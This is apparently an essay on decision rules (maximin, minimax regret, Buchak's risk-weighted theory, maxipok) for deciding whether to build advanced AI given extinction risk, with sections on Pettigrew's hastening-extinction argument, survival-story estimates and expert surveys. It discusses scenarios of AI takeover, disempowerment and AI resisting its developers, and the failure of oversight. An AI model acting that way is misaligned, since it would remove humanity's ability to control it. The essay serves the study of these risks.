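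The distinction between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one could still matter without being absolute. The adviser might count a risk of extinction that she creates as three times as bad as an equal risk that she fails to remove. If she considered only extinction and put the other threat at 30%, she would build only if the risk from AI was below 10%. Many people would find that more reasonable than treating the two risks alike, but she can't apply this weighting without a rough idea of both probabilities.

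## What do less extreme rules recommend, and is extinction the worst case?

Maximin depends only on the worst outcomes, while expected value needs a single figure for the risk. Decision theorists have proposed several rules in between, which guard against bad outcomes but give some weight to what the adviser could gain. These rules give different recommendations for the original table, where Build is worth 100 or 0 and Hold back is worth 40.

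### Regret and optimism

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and criticised maximin for its pessimism, as Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount. His alternative, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one available in the same state. The shortfall is the option's regret:

regret(a, s) = (highest value of any option in state s) − u(a, s)

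The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the adviser holds back and AI would have been controllable, she gets 40 when she could have had 100, a regret of 60. If she builds and AI proves uncontrollable, she gets 0 when she could have had 40, a regret of 40. So she builds. (Regret here just means a loss, since nobody would be left to feel any.)

If Hold back is worth 70, the largest regrets are 70 for Build and 30 for Hold back, so the adviser holds back. She switches when Hold back is worth 50, as would someone who maximised expected value and thought the risk was 50%. She may have chosen minimax regret to avoid guessing the probability, but in this table she acts as if she had guessed 50%.

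Dominitz and Manski find the rule appealing because an option's largest regret measures how far it could fall short of the best choice. The rule's best-known fault is that adding an option she would never choose can reverse her choice between the other two. Suppose AI would prove uncontrollable only if extra intelligence brings enormous power. A third option, enhancing human brains, might then be worth 75 if AI is uncontrollable and 10 if it is controllable, since in that case enhancement would be expensive and achieve little. Build's largest regret rises from 40 to 75, Hold back's stays at 60, and enhancement's is 90. She rejects enhancement, but adding it to the options has changed her choice from Build to Hold back.

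The rule also ignores probabilities, as maximin does. When Hold back's largest regret is 70, she holds back. If she also considers the pandemic that only controllable AI could stop, that regret rises to 100 and she builds, even if the pandemic has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested looking at an option's best outcome as well as its worst, and mixing the two:

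value(a) = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

The weight on the worst outcome, α, measures pessimism. At 100% the rule becomes maximin. Build is worth 100(1 − α), so the adviser builds when α is below 60%. This matches her break-even risk because the formula is the same when there are only two outcomes. But α describes her temperament, not the evidence, so she would have no reason under the rule to change α even if she learned that AI was much safer than she had thought.

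Hurwicz's rule is easy to exploit because it rewards a high best case. If an enthusiast persuades her that success is worth 1,000 instead of 100, she builds unless α is above 96%. The more familiar complaint is that the rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. It ranks two plans for building AI equally if both are worth 100 at best and 0 at worst, even if the first is worth 90 in every other state and the second is worth 10.

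### A range of probabilities

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because they would have to give red and black each less than a 50% chance, and the two chances must add up to 100%. Daniel Ellsberg made choices like these famous in 1961.

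Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989, called maxmin expected utility, that permits them. The chooser uses a set of probabilities she considers reasonable instead of a single one. She calculates each option's expected utility at every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Suppose the adviser thinks the risk from AI lies between 5% and 70%. Build's expected value is then between 30 and 95. She holds back because the lowest expected value, 30, is less than the 40 for holding back. If her range runs from 5% to 50%, Build's lowest expected value is 50, so she builds. Maximin recommends holding back in both cases. Unlike maximin, this rule lets evidence change her mind, provided the evidence lowers the top of her range. It also favors options that do well even if her estimates are too optimistic.

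The usual complaint, though, is that this rule ignores the bottom of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is between 5% and 70% chooses exactly as she would if she were sure it was 70%. A softer version combines this rule with Hurwicz's and takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. With three-quarters of the weight on the lowest, Build is worth 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 95, or about 46, and she builds. She would hold back only if she put at least about 85% of the weight on the lowest. The softer version can therefore reverse the answer, but she again has to put a number on her own pessimism.

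### Weighting outcomes by rank

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory to explain the preference of his example birdwatcher, Sheila, for 49 new species for certain over an even chance of 100 or none. She is cautious because she cares more about what happens if things go badly, not because she values each extra bird less, as people value extra wealth less in Jones's model.

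To apply the theory, start with an option's worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied not by the probability of getting it but by a function r of that probability. For an option with two outcomes:

REU(a) = worst + r(probability of best) × (best − worst)

If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an even chance of an improvement counts as only a quarter, and a 90% chance counts as 81%. For the adviser,

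REU(Build) = 100 × (1 − p)²

which equals 40 when p is about 37%. Her break-even risk therefore falls from 60% to 37%. Where Hold back is worth 95, the break-even risk falls from 5% to about 2.5%.

The table shows when she would build under each rule.

| Rule | Hold back worth 40 | Hold back worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Risk below 60% | Risk below 30% |
| Minimax regret | Always | Never |
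| Hurwicz | Weight on worst outcome below 60% | Weight below 30% |
| Maxmin expected utility | Top of range below 60% | Top of range below 30% |
| Buchak, r(x) = x² | Risk below 37% | Risk below 16% |

For most of these rules, raising the value of Hold back from 40 to 70 changes the answer at least as much as switching rules does. Two people who argue about which rule is rational may actually be disagreeing about how good life without advanced AI would be.

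Buchak's theory favors options whose worst outcomes are relatively good. Critics object that people who follow it can end up with less than they could have had for certain. Suppose Sheila makes a second trip the next day. One reserve again offers 49 species for certain. The other offers 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't, the reverse of the first day's gamble. If she plays safe on both days, she sees 98 species, when gambling on both days would have guaranteed her 100.

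Pettigrew answers that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will foresee what she would do on the second day and take both gambles. If she doesn't know, he thinks her loss is not a serious problem, because people who maximise expected utility can also make two bets that together are sure to lose money if their beliefs change in between. This is a good defence of Sheila, but a government often won't know what choices about AI it will face later, so it may sometimes turn down two gambles whose risks would have cancelled out.

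### Good enough outcomes

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The rule is meant for people who care about the very long run and think nothing else matters much by comparison.

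In the table, what maxipok recommends depends on whether 40 counts as OK. If it does, Hold back is certain to be OK and Build is OK only if AI proves controllable, so the adviser holds back at any risk above zero. If 40 isn't OK, because never building advanced AI would waste most of humanity's potential, Hold back has no chance of being OK and she builds at any risk below 100%. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so someone who follows him can't assume that maxipok favours caution. A long delay is different from never building, since it keeps the potential open.

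Maxipok favours options that make ruin less likely, whereas maximin ignores how likely ruin is. Its main fault is that it treats all OK outcomes alike. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this would be justified only if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and they reject that view. Their summary for Forethought, *Against Maxipok*, says that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people could influence which ones do. Suppose one way of building AI has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 100, and another has a 91% chance of leading to a future worth 50, where a few people keep most of the power. If both futures are OK, maxipok favours the second, although its expected value is only about half as high.

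A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against Maxipok* wrote that maxipok may be a valuable heuristic even if the strong version is false. That seems fair, since someone choosing between research projects may do well to ask which one most reduces the chance of ruin. But a government choosing between Build and Hold back needs to know how good the OK outcomes are.

Robust satisficing also looks for an option that is good enough. The adviser sets a minimum expected value and picks the option that would still reach it if her estimates were badly wrong. If her minimum is 30, Build reaches it only while the risk is 70% or less, and Hold back reaches it at any risk, so she holds back. If her minimum is 50, Build reaches it while the risk is 50% or less, and Hold back never does, so she builds. The rule favors options that tolerate errors in the estimates, which is attractive when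 nobody trusts them. But the answer depends on the minimum, and people who want to build will naturally set it above 40.

### A future worse than extinction

All these calculations treat extinction as the worst outcome. Pettigrew argues that a long and miserable future would be far worse, and that once we include it, risk aversion may no longer be a reason to keep humanity alive.

He describes four futures and values each by the pleasure it contains minus the pain. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

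| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: ten billion people suffering for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the long miserable future, most people might be slaves to a small oligarchy. Pettigrew then imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other probabilities change in proportion, so lowering the probability of extinction makes both the long happy future and the long miserable one more likely.

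By expected value, the donor should clearly support the Happy Future Fund. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, and it is a hundred times as likely. The donation adds about a billion years of very happy life. Saving a hundred young children for certain would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

Suppose the donor uses Buchak's theory with r(x) = x^1.5, a moderately cautious rule that treats an even chance of 100 species or none as about as good as 35 for certain. The weight on the long happy future drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the long miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. Misery then has nearly five times the weight of happiness, so making survival more likely makes things worse overall, and the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

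Pettigrew sets out the argument in four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one the correct decision theory recommends when it uses certain attitudes of the chooser's and others that morality sets.
2. Buchak's theory is the correct one.
3. The chooser should use her own probabilities and attitude to risk, if they are reasonable, but the values morality requires.
4. As things stand, a moderately risk-averse person does best, by that theory, to support the Quiet End Foundation.

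It follows that a moderately risk-averse person should help to hasten extinction. Pettigrew also gives a stronger argument that everyone should, whatever their own attitude to risk. He imagines the leader of eight climbers roped together, who must decide, without asking the others, whether to attempt a stretch where a fall would badly injure them all. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who risk harming others should give extra weight to the views of the most cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he thinks even a donor who is willing to take risks may have to choose cautiously for them.

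He doesn't recommend extinction and says he doesn't know what to conclude. Many readers will take the result as proof that one of the premises is false.

Buchak applied the same theory to the long-run future in a 2019 lecture and reached a different conclusion. According to Pettigrew, she argued that people must choose reducing the chance of extinction over improving health today, but must choose improving health today over raising the chance of a wonderful distant future. Both conclusions make sense if extinction is among the worst possible outcomes, because risk-averse people care more about making the worst outcomes less likely than about making the best ones more likely. But if endless misery is also possible, preventing extinction makes the worst outcome more likely.

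Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* likewise applies Buchak's theory to a list of possibilities that leaves out endless misery. Its bad states are combinations of immense suffering among hens, immense suffering among shrimp, and an existential catastrophe that destroys the value of the future. A cautious person's view of extinction can therefore depend on whether the list includes something worse.

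### Ways to resist the argument

Pettigrew's values may understate how good a happy future would be. It might also contain great art and science, which are good over and above the pleasure they give, while nothing comparable makes the miserable future worse. Pettigrew finds that his conclusion still holds if this makes the happy future 2.5 times as good, but by his formulas it fails at three times. A slightly more cautious donor, with an exponent of 1.6, would still favour extinction if the happy future were eight times as good.

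He is less convinced by the idea that humanity's existence is good in itself. He thinks we value human existence for what people might do with it, such as creating things and caring for one another, and people in the miserable future never do those things. People's wish for humanity to continue doesn't help the argument much either, because they want it to continue in a way that is good on balance, and the miserable future would thwart that wish too.

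The probabilities look like a weaker point. Pettigrew shows that his result holds whatever the probability of extinction is, but he gives much less attention to the probability of endless misery. If that were 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, then under his own formulas the donor with an exponent of 1.5 should support the Happy Future Fund. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so a moderately risk-averse person has little reason to trust either answer. For someone more cautious, the answer would change only if the probability fell further.

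Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) raise a more practical objection in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They argue that even if avoiding endless misery comes first, one can work on that directly, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a happy or middling future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Pettigrew partly anticipates this by letting both charities spend some of their money on improving the future if there is one. The Happy Future Fund then quickly becomes the better choice for the donor with an exponent of 1.5, though less easily for someone with an exponent of 2.

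They also doubt that humanity could go extinct peacefully. People won't all agree to stop having children, and violent or reckless attempts at extinction could leave survivors in a worse world. They count building advanced AI among these attempts, because it might take power from people without killing them. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks fear of a miserable future is a reason to build dangerous AI.

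The stronger argument has problems too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the leader should turn back simply because she shouldn't impose a serious risk of harm on people who haven't agreed to it, which needs no special rule about cautious people. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist, and so which attitudes to risk there will be. Suppose someone could have a child in their turbulent twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or they could wait until their thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up loving risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have had the other, because a cautious person would prefer the certain outcome and a risk-lover would prefer the gamble.

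That objection doesn't apply to the weaker argument, which uses only the donor's own caution. One can resist that argument by rejecting Buchak's theory, at least for moral choices. Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when someone's preferences are altruistic.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which the theory seems to go wrong. Suppose there are two planets, ours and another, with a 30% chance that both become dystopias and a 70% chance that both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0. With r(x) = x², the gamble on a single planet is worth −2, so a cautious person would rather have no civilisation there. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation there too. The theory values dying out now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, yet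 waiting seems better because it might stop a gamble that the theory counts as bad.

This happens because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. The new middling outcome, two dead planets, takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory. It is at least a reason not to use the theory to decide whether humanity should exist.

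### Rules that look only at the worst outcome

Pettigrew needs particular numbers to reach his conclusion, but someone who follows maximin needs hardly any. Suppose a lasting tyranny, valued at −100, could arise whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Suppose also, unrealistically, that a quick and painless extinction could be chosen with certainty.

| Option | AI controllable | AI uncontrollable | Lasting tyranny |
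|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 (extinction) | −100 |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | −100 |
| Quick extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours quick extinction, even if the chance of tyranny is one in a billion. An adviser who adopted the rule because she feared extinction would have to choose extinction. Minimax regret ranks all three options equally because each has a largest regret of 100. Under Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 55% on the worst outcome, the adviser would have chosen to build in the original table, but now she would also choose extinction.

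If she uses the probabilities, she gets a more sensible answer. Suppose tyranny has a 1% chance and the other two states are equally likely. Build then has an expected value of 48.5 and Hold back 38.6. Under Buchak's theory with r(x) = x², which is more cautious, Hold back is worth about 37 and Build about 22. Quick extinction is worth 0 under both rules, far below either option, because good outcomes are likely in this table. In Pettigrew's model, by contrast, nearly all the good lies in a future with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

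Maxipok doesn't recommend quick extinction either, since extinction is never OK. But it ranks endless misery as no worse than extinction, so it would recommend a 10% risk of misery over an 11% risk of extinction, whereas most people would choose the extinction risk.

Dominitz and Manski note that even if the options, values and rule stay the same, changing the list of possible states can greatly change the choice. They think the list should include all credible possibilities and take account of what we know.

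If Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are right, nobody can guarantee a quick extinction, and even trying to cause one could lead to endless misery. Every real option then has endless misery as its worst outcome, so maximin and the acceptance condition fail just as they did when every option risked extinction. Accepting extinction wouldn't help, because it would no longer be the worst case.

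## Does ignorance of the probability favour building or holding back?

Some people think that not knowing the probability of extinction is a reason to build advanced AI, or a reason to hold back. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, and that we should therefore go ahead. His critics reply that people who can't foresee the outcome have no good reason to feel safe.

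### Taking the plunge

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels first appeared, nobody had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He thinks that people who argue themselves into expecting extinction from AI suffer from an "illusion of predictability". In his view, it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated world might hold together, so people get gloomier the longer they talk about the future. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He still supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

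Cowen expects readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. For decades Americans have lived in a dominant country without radical technological change, and he thinks both conditions are ending whatever we do about AI. He argues that if we hold back, we will face the upheaval anyway and perhaps get nothing in return, while AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity. He also sees no prospect of international cooperation, so he expects China to shape the technology if America waits.

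The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander tried three versions of this argument and found none of them strong.

Cowen might mean that almost nothing kills humanity, so we should assume AI won't until someone shows otherwise. Alexander asks us to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We have no record of such visits, but nobody would find that reassuring. With AI, the record depends on what we compare it to. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, an ancestor of ours has about a dozen times given rise to a more intelligent species that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The record of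 inventions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

Or Cowen might mean that there are so many possible futures that each is unlikely. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion. Someone who listed a hundred such possibilities could give death a 1% chance, and could halve that by listing a hundred more. The third version is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

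Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make extinction unlikely. But he doesn't answer Cowen's claim that we can't stand still, which is the best part of Cowen's argument and doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. If Cowen is right, Hold back has a lower value in the adviser's table. If life without advanced AI is worth 20 instead of 40, her break-even risk rises from 60% to 80%, though she still has to judge whether the risk is below 80%. Cowen also says nobody can foresee the future, yet he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that waiting could gain us nothing and that countries won't cooperate.

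Some dangers of a technology are also easier to predict than its long-run effects. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen* notes that engineers can predict that a certain design of nuclear plant might melt down, even if they can't predict what nuclear power will do to society. Predicting whether a particular AI system would resist its developers may be more like predicting a meltdown than predicting the social effects of nuclear power.

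Ignorance doesn't make extinction likely either. Alexander suggests giving a 50% probability to any statement we know nothing about, such as a nonsense sentence. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will enslave everyone" and "AI will make everyone free and rich" can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one can come true. Alexander reached his own 33% estimate for extinction by thinking about the question. Someone who was 99% sure of doom, or 99.99% sure of safety, should still become less sure on realising how little they know, but that realisation doesn't determine how much less sure they should be.

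### Starting from doom

One way to get a number is to break the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start by supposing that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity. They look for ways this could fail to happen, and find four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
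- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: AI has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of failure:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier escapes have failed. "Destruction" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives, and the period is a few thousand years.

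The table shows results for five imaginary people. The four middle columns give the chance that each escape works. The last column is calculated from the same numbers but leaves out the two plateaus.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | Chance if extremely powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
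| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The adviser needs the last column because she wants to know what happens if people build extremely powerful AI, and in both plateau stories nobody does. If her break-even risk is 60%, she should hold back, because the cultural plateau fan's figure for the risk if people do build is 72%. The fan's overall figure of 48% seems to favour building, but it is low partly because a ban might stop anyone from building.

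Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident, because each escape faces a problem. AI has been improving quickly and attracts a great deal of money and talent. A ban would need every major country to give up AI's benefits. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. They conclude that the overall risk is at least about 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did, to keep their estimate of the overall risk from exceeding 5%.

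The method makes people say which escape they are relying on, but the final figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a response to an earlier version of the paper, shows how easily the figure changes. The best way to supervise powerful AI may be with other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half the chance of successful oversight depends on this. That half is lost if alignment fails, which raises the moderate optimist's overall chance of destruction from 6.25% to about 9.4%. But there could be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If there were four of these, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction would instead fall to 0.39%. The moderate optimist's 50% figures came from ignorance, and someone equally ignorant could just as well arrive at 0.39% or 9.4%.

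The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly argues that leaving out ways to survive turns the result into an upper bound. He suggests one that seems to be missing, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a possible fifth story, but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list. But a list of ways to survive can't draw on the kind of experience we have with parties, because nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence.

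Grossi also describes how trying one escape could make another less likely to work. People might try to ban powerful AI and cut funding for research, and someone might build it anyway. Humanity would then have to oversee a new system with old methods. The multiplication allows for this if the later estimates take the failed ban into account, but someone estimating the four numbers could easily forget to do that.

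Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper doesn't show that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity, since countries also have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power, and people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the comparison, but it doesn't show how often a conflict would end in extinction.

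### Harms that build up slowly

Vredenburgh objects that the method seems designed for sudden disasters. She draws on Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden attack, from accumulative ones. Accumulative risks work like a financial crisis. Banks lend to one another and gradually hold less cash, and nothing seems wrong until a shock brings down the whole system. Many AI systems, none of them superintelligent, could weaken political, economic and military institutions in the same way. A technical plateau would then not save humanity, because the systems that already existed would be enough to cause the disaster. A ban would be less likely too, because there might be no serious accident to provoke one until it was too late. (She also doubts that a precautionary rule would catch such a risk, since no single step adds much.)

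Cappelen and colleagues reply that their method covers slow disasters because it looks thousands of years ahead. Fairly weak systems that drove humanity extinct over several centuries would count as "extremely powerful", so there would have been no technical plateau. This keeps the formula correct but makes a plateau harder to achieve, since AI has to stay too weak to destroy humanity even slowly. Someone who estimated the chance of a plateau with only a sudden takeover in mind should lower that estimate. If the moderate optimist cut the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 25%, the chance of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 9.4%.

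Vredenburgh adds that the paper leaves out futures in which people survive with miserably low welfare. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this is very likely, asking why an AI that wanted humanity's resources badly enough to push people down to subsistence would stop there. They may be right about competition for resources, but the slow decay Vredenburgh describes doesn't require any system to want anything.

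### What surveys and forecasters say

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One version of their question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Other respondents were asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause this outcome, with no time limit, and their median was 10%. The broader question about AI advances in general, also with no time limit, had a median of only 5%, although losing control is just one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe. Many respondents probably didn't have a settled figure in mind.

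In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the same people might answer differently now.

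The choice between median and mean can matter as much as the choice of survey. If the adviser thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, she should use the mean, because a few high estimates add a lot to the expected loss. If Hold back is worth 95, she breaks even at a 5% risk, which is the researchers' median. Their mean is well above 5%, and the superforecasters' median is far below it. If Hold back is worth 40, she would build on any of these figures. Like the overall figures in the survival stories, the survey figures understate the risk of building because they include futures in which nobody builds extremely powerful AI.

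*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't use any of these estimates. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids from physics and thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a tested theory to work from. A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't help much, because ordinary scoring can barely detect people who exaggerate rare dangers. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, it could take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. The essay also suggests that estimates may be too high, partly because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

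These are good reasons not to treat 3% as a measurement. But they also count against anyone who is confident that the risk is one in a million, since that person has no record or tested theory either. The adviser still has to choose, and she would do better to check whether her choice still makes sense across a wide range of estimates than to replace 3% with zero.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

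People who dismiss the risk sometimes compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky introduced in 2007 and Bostrom made better known. In Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, so the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is then a thousand days, and he hands over the wallet. However small a probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it.

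The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in 2009 while studying climate change, and it arises with the utility formula that Jones uses. When θ is 2, someone consuming a hundredth of the basic amount has a utility of −99, and someone consuming a thousandth has a utility of −999. Each tenfold fall is about ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also at least a tenth as likely as the one before, the expected loss has no limit. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is roughly that when people have to learn from limited data how bad things could get, extreme outcomes may remain likely enough to make the expected loss unlimited. Society should then apparently give up almost anything to make the future slightly safer.

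Weitzman suggested setting a limit on how bad the outcome could be, though the answer then depends on the limit chosen. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, such as utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The adviser's table already has a limit, because extinction is worth 0.

Another response is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than about one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, a risk that healthy men of that age don't worry about. But one can divide any danger into smaller ones. A 1% chance of extinction might come from a thousand different disasters, each with a chance of one in 100,000, and someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole 1%.

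The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every solution to this problem is hard to accept. Suppose you are sure of a good outcome, and someone offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of a vastly better one. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one like it. After 20,000 such trades, you have about two chances in a billion of an unimaginably good outcome and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, you must either refuse an enormous improvement at some point because it slightly lowers the probability, or give up transitivity.

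A 5% risk of extinction raises none of these puzzles. It is higher than the 2% risk of death that patients over 90 face with a hip replacement, which nobody considers a case of Pascal's mugging. Even if we count only the eight billion people alive today, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million. These figures don't prove that building is wrong, because the benefits may be enormous too, but nobody can dismiss them by saying that the probability is negligible.

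If someone puts the risk at one in a billion, the expected deaths among people now alive come to only eight, so the risk hardly matters on the person-affecting view. It could still matter a great deal on the impersonal view. If extinction would mean the loss of ten billion billion years of human life, as in Pettigrew's example, then a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of ten billion years, about as many as 250 million people now alive have left. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair here. Someone who accepts the calculation must also count tiny chances that favour building, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that only advanced AI could save humanity from some other threat.

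*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether philosophers who dismiss the danger think it is negligible, or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. If they think the risk is negligible, say one in a billion, they need strong evidence, because that is an extremely confident estimate. Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee the future doesn't provide that evidence.

### Who has to prove their case?

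According to the podcast description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen thinks people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power for the sake of an uncertain risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the burden of proof on sceptics instead. They think sceptics rely on unexamined assumptions about how humanity will survive, and should have to say which route to survival they expect to work.

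In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Courts make the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms do the reverse, treating many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack in order to miss as few real heart attacks as possible. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather made it too dangerous to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died. Price thinks the case for setting the danger aside would have to be exceptionally strong when eight billion lives are at stake.

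He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. That limit is hard to accept as a rule for whether to build, because in the adviser's table it would make sense only if holding back were almost exactly as good as success.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a different reason for putting the burden on those who want restrictions. It argues that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a ban that rests only on someone's guess. But people can also reasonably reject the belief that advanced AI is safe, and they will share the consequences if developers are wrong.

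Waiting for direct evidence before taking any precaution may be dangerous too. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that gathering evidence about the danger usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if it is real. Getting the evidence may therefore mean running the experiment that the precaution was meant to prevent.

Much of this dispute goes away if people say what they want the proof for. Suppose the adviser is going to build, and a safety programme would halve the risk of extinction at a loss of 0.1 points. The programme is worthwhile at any risk above 0.2%, so even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would justify it. If Hold back is worth 40, she would need a risk above 60% to justify holding back altogether.

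## Should each step be judged, or the whole course?

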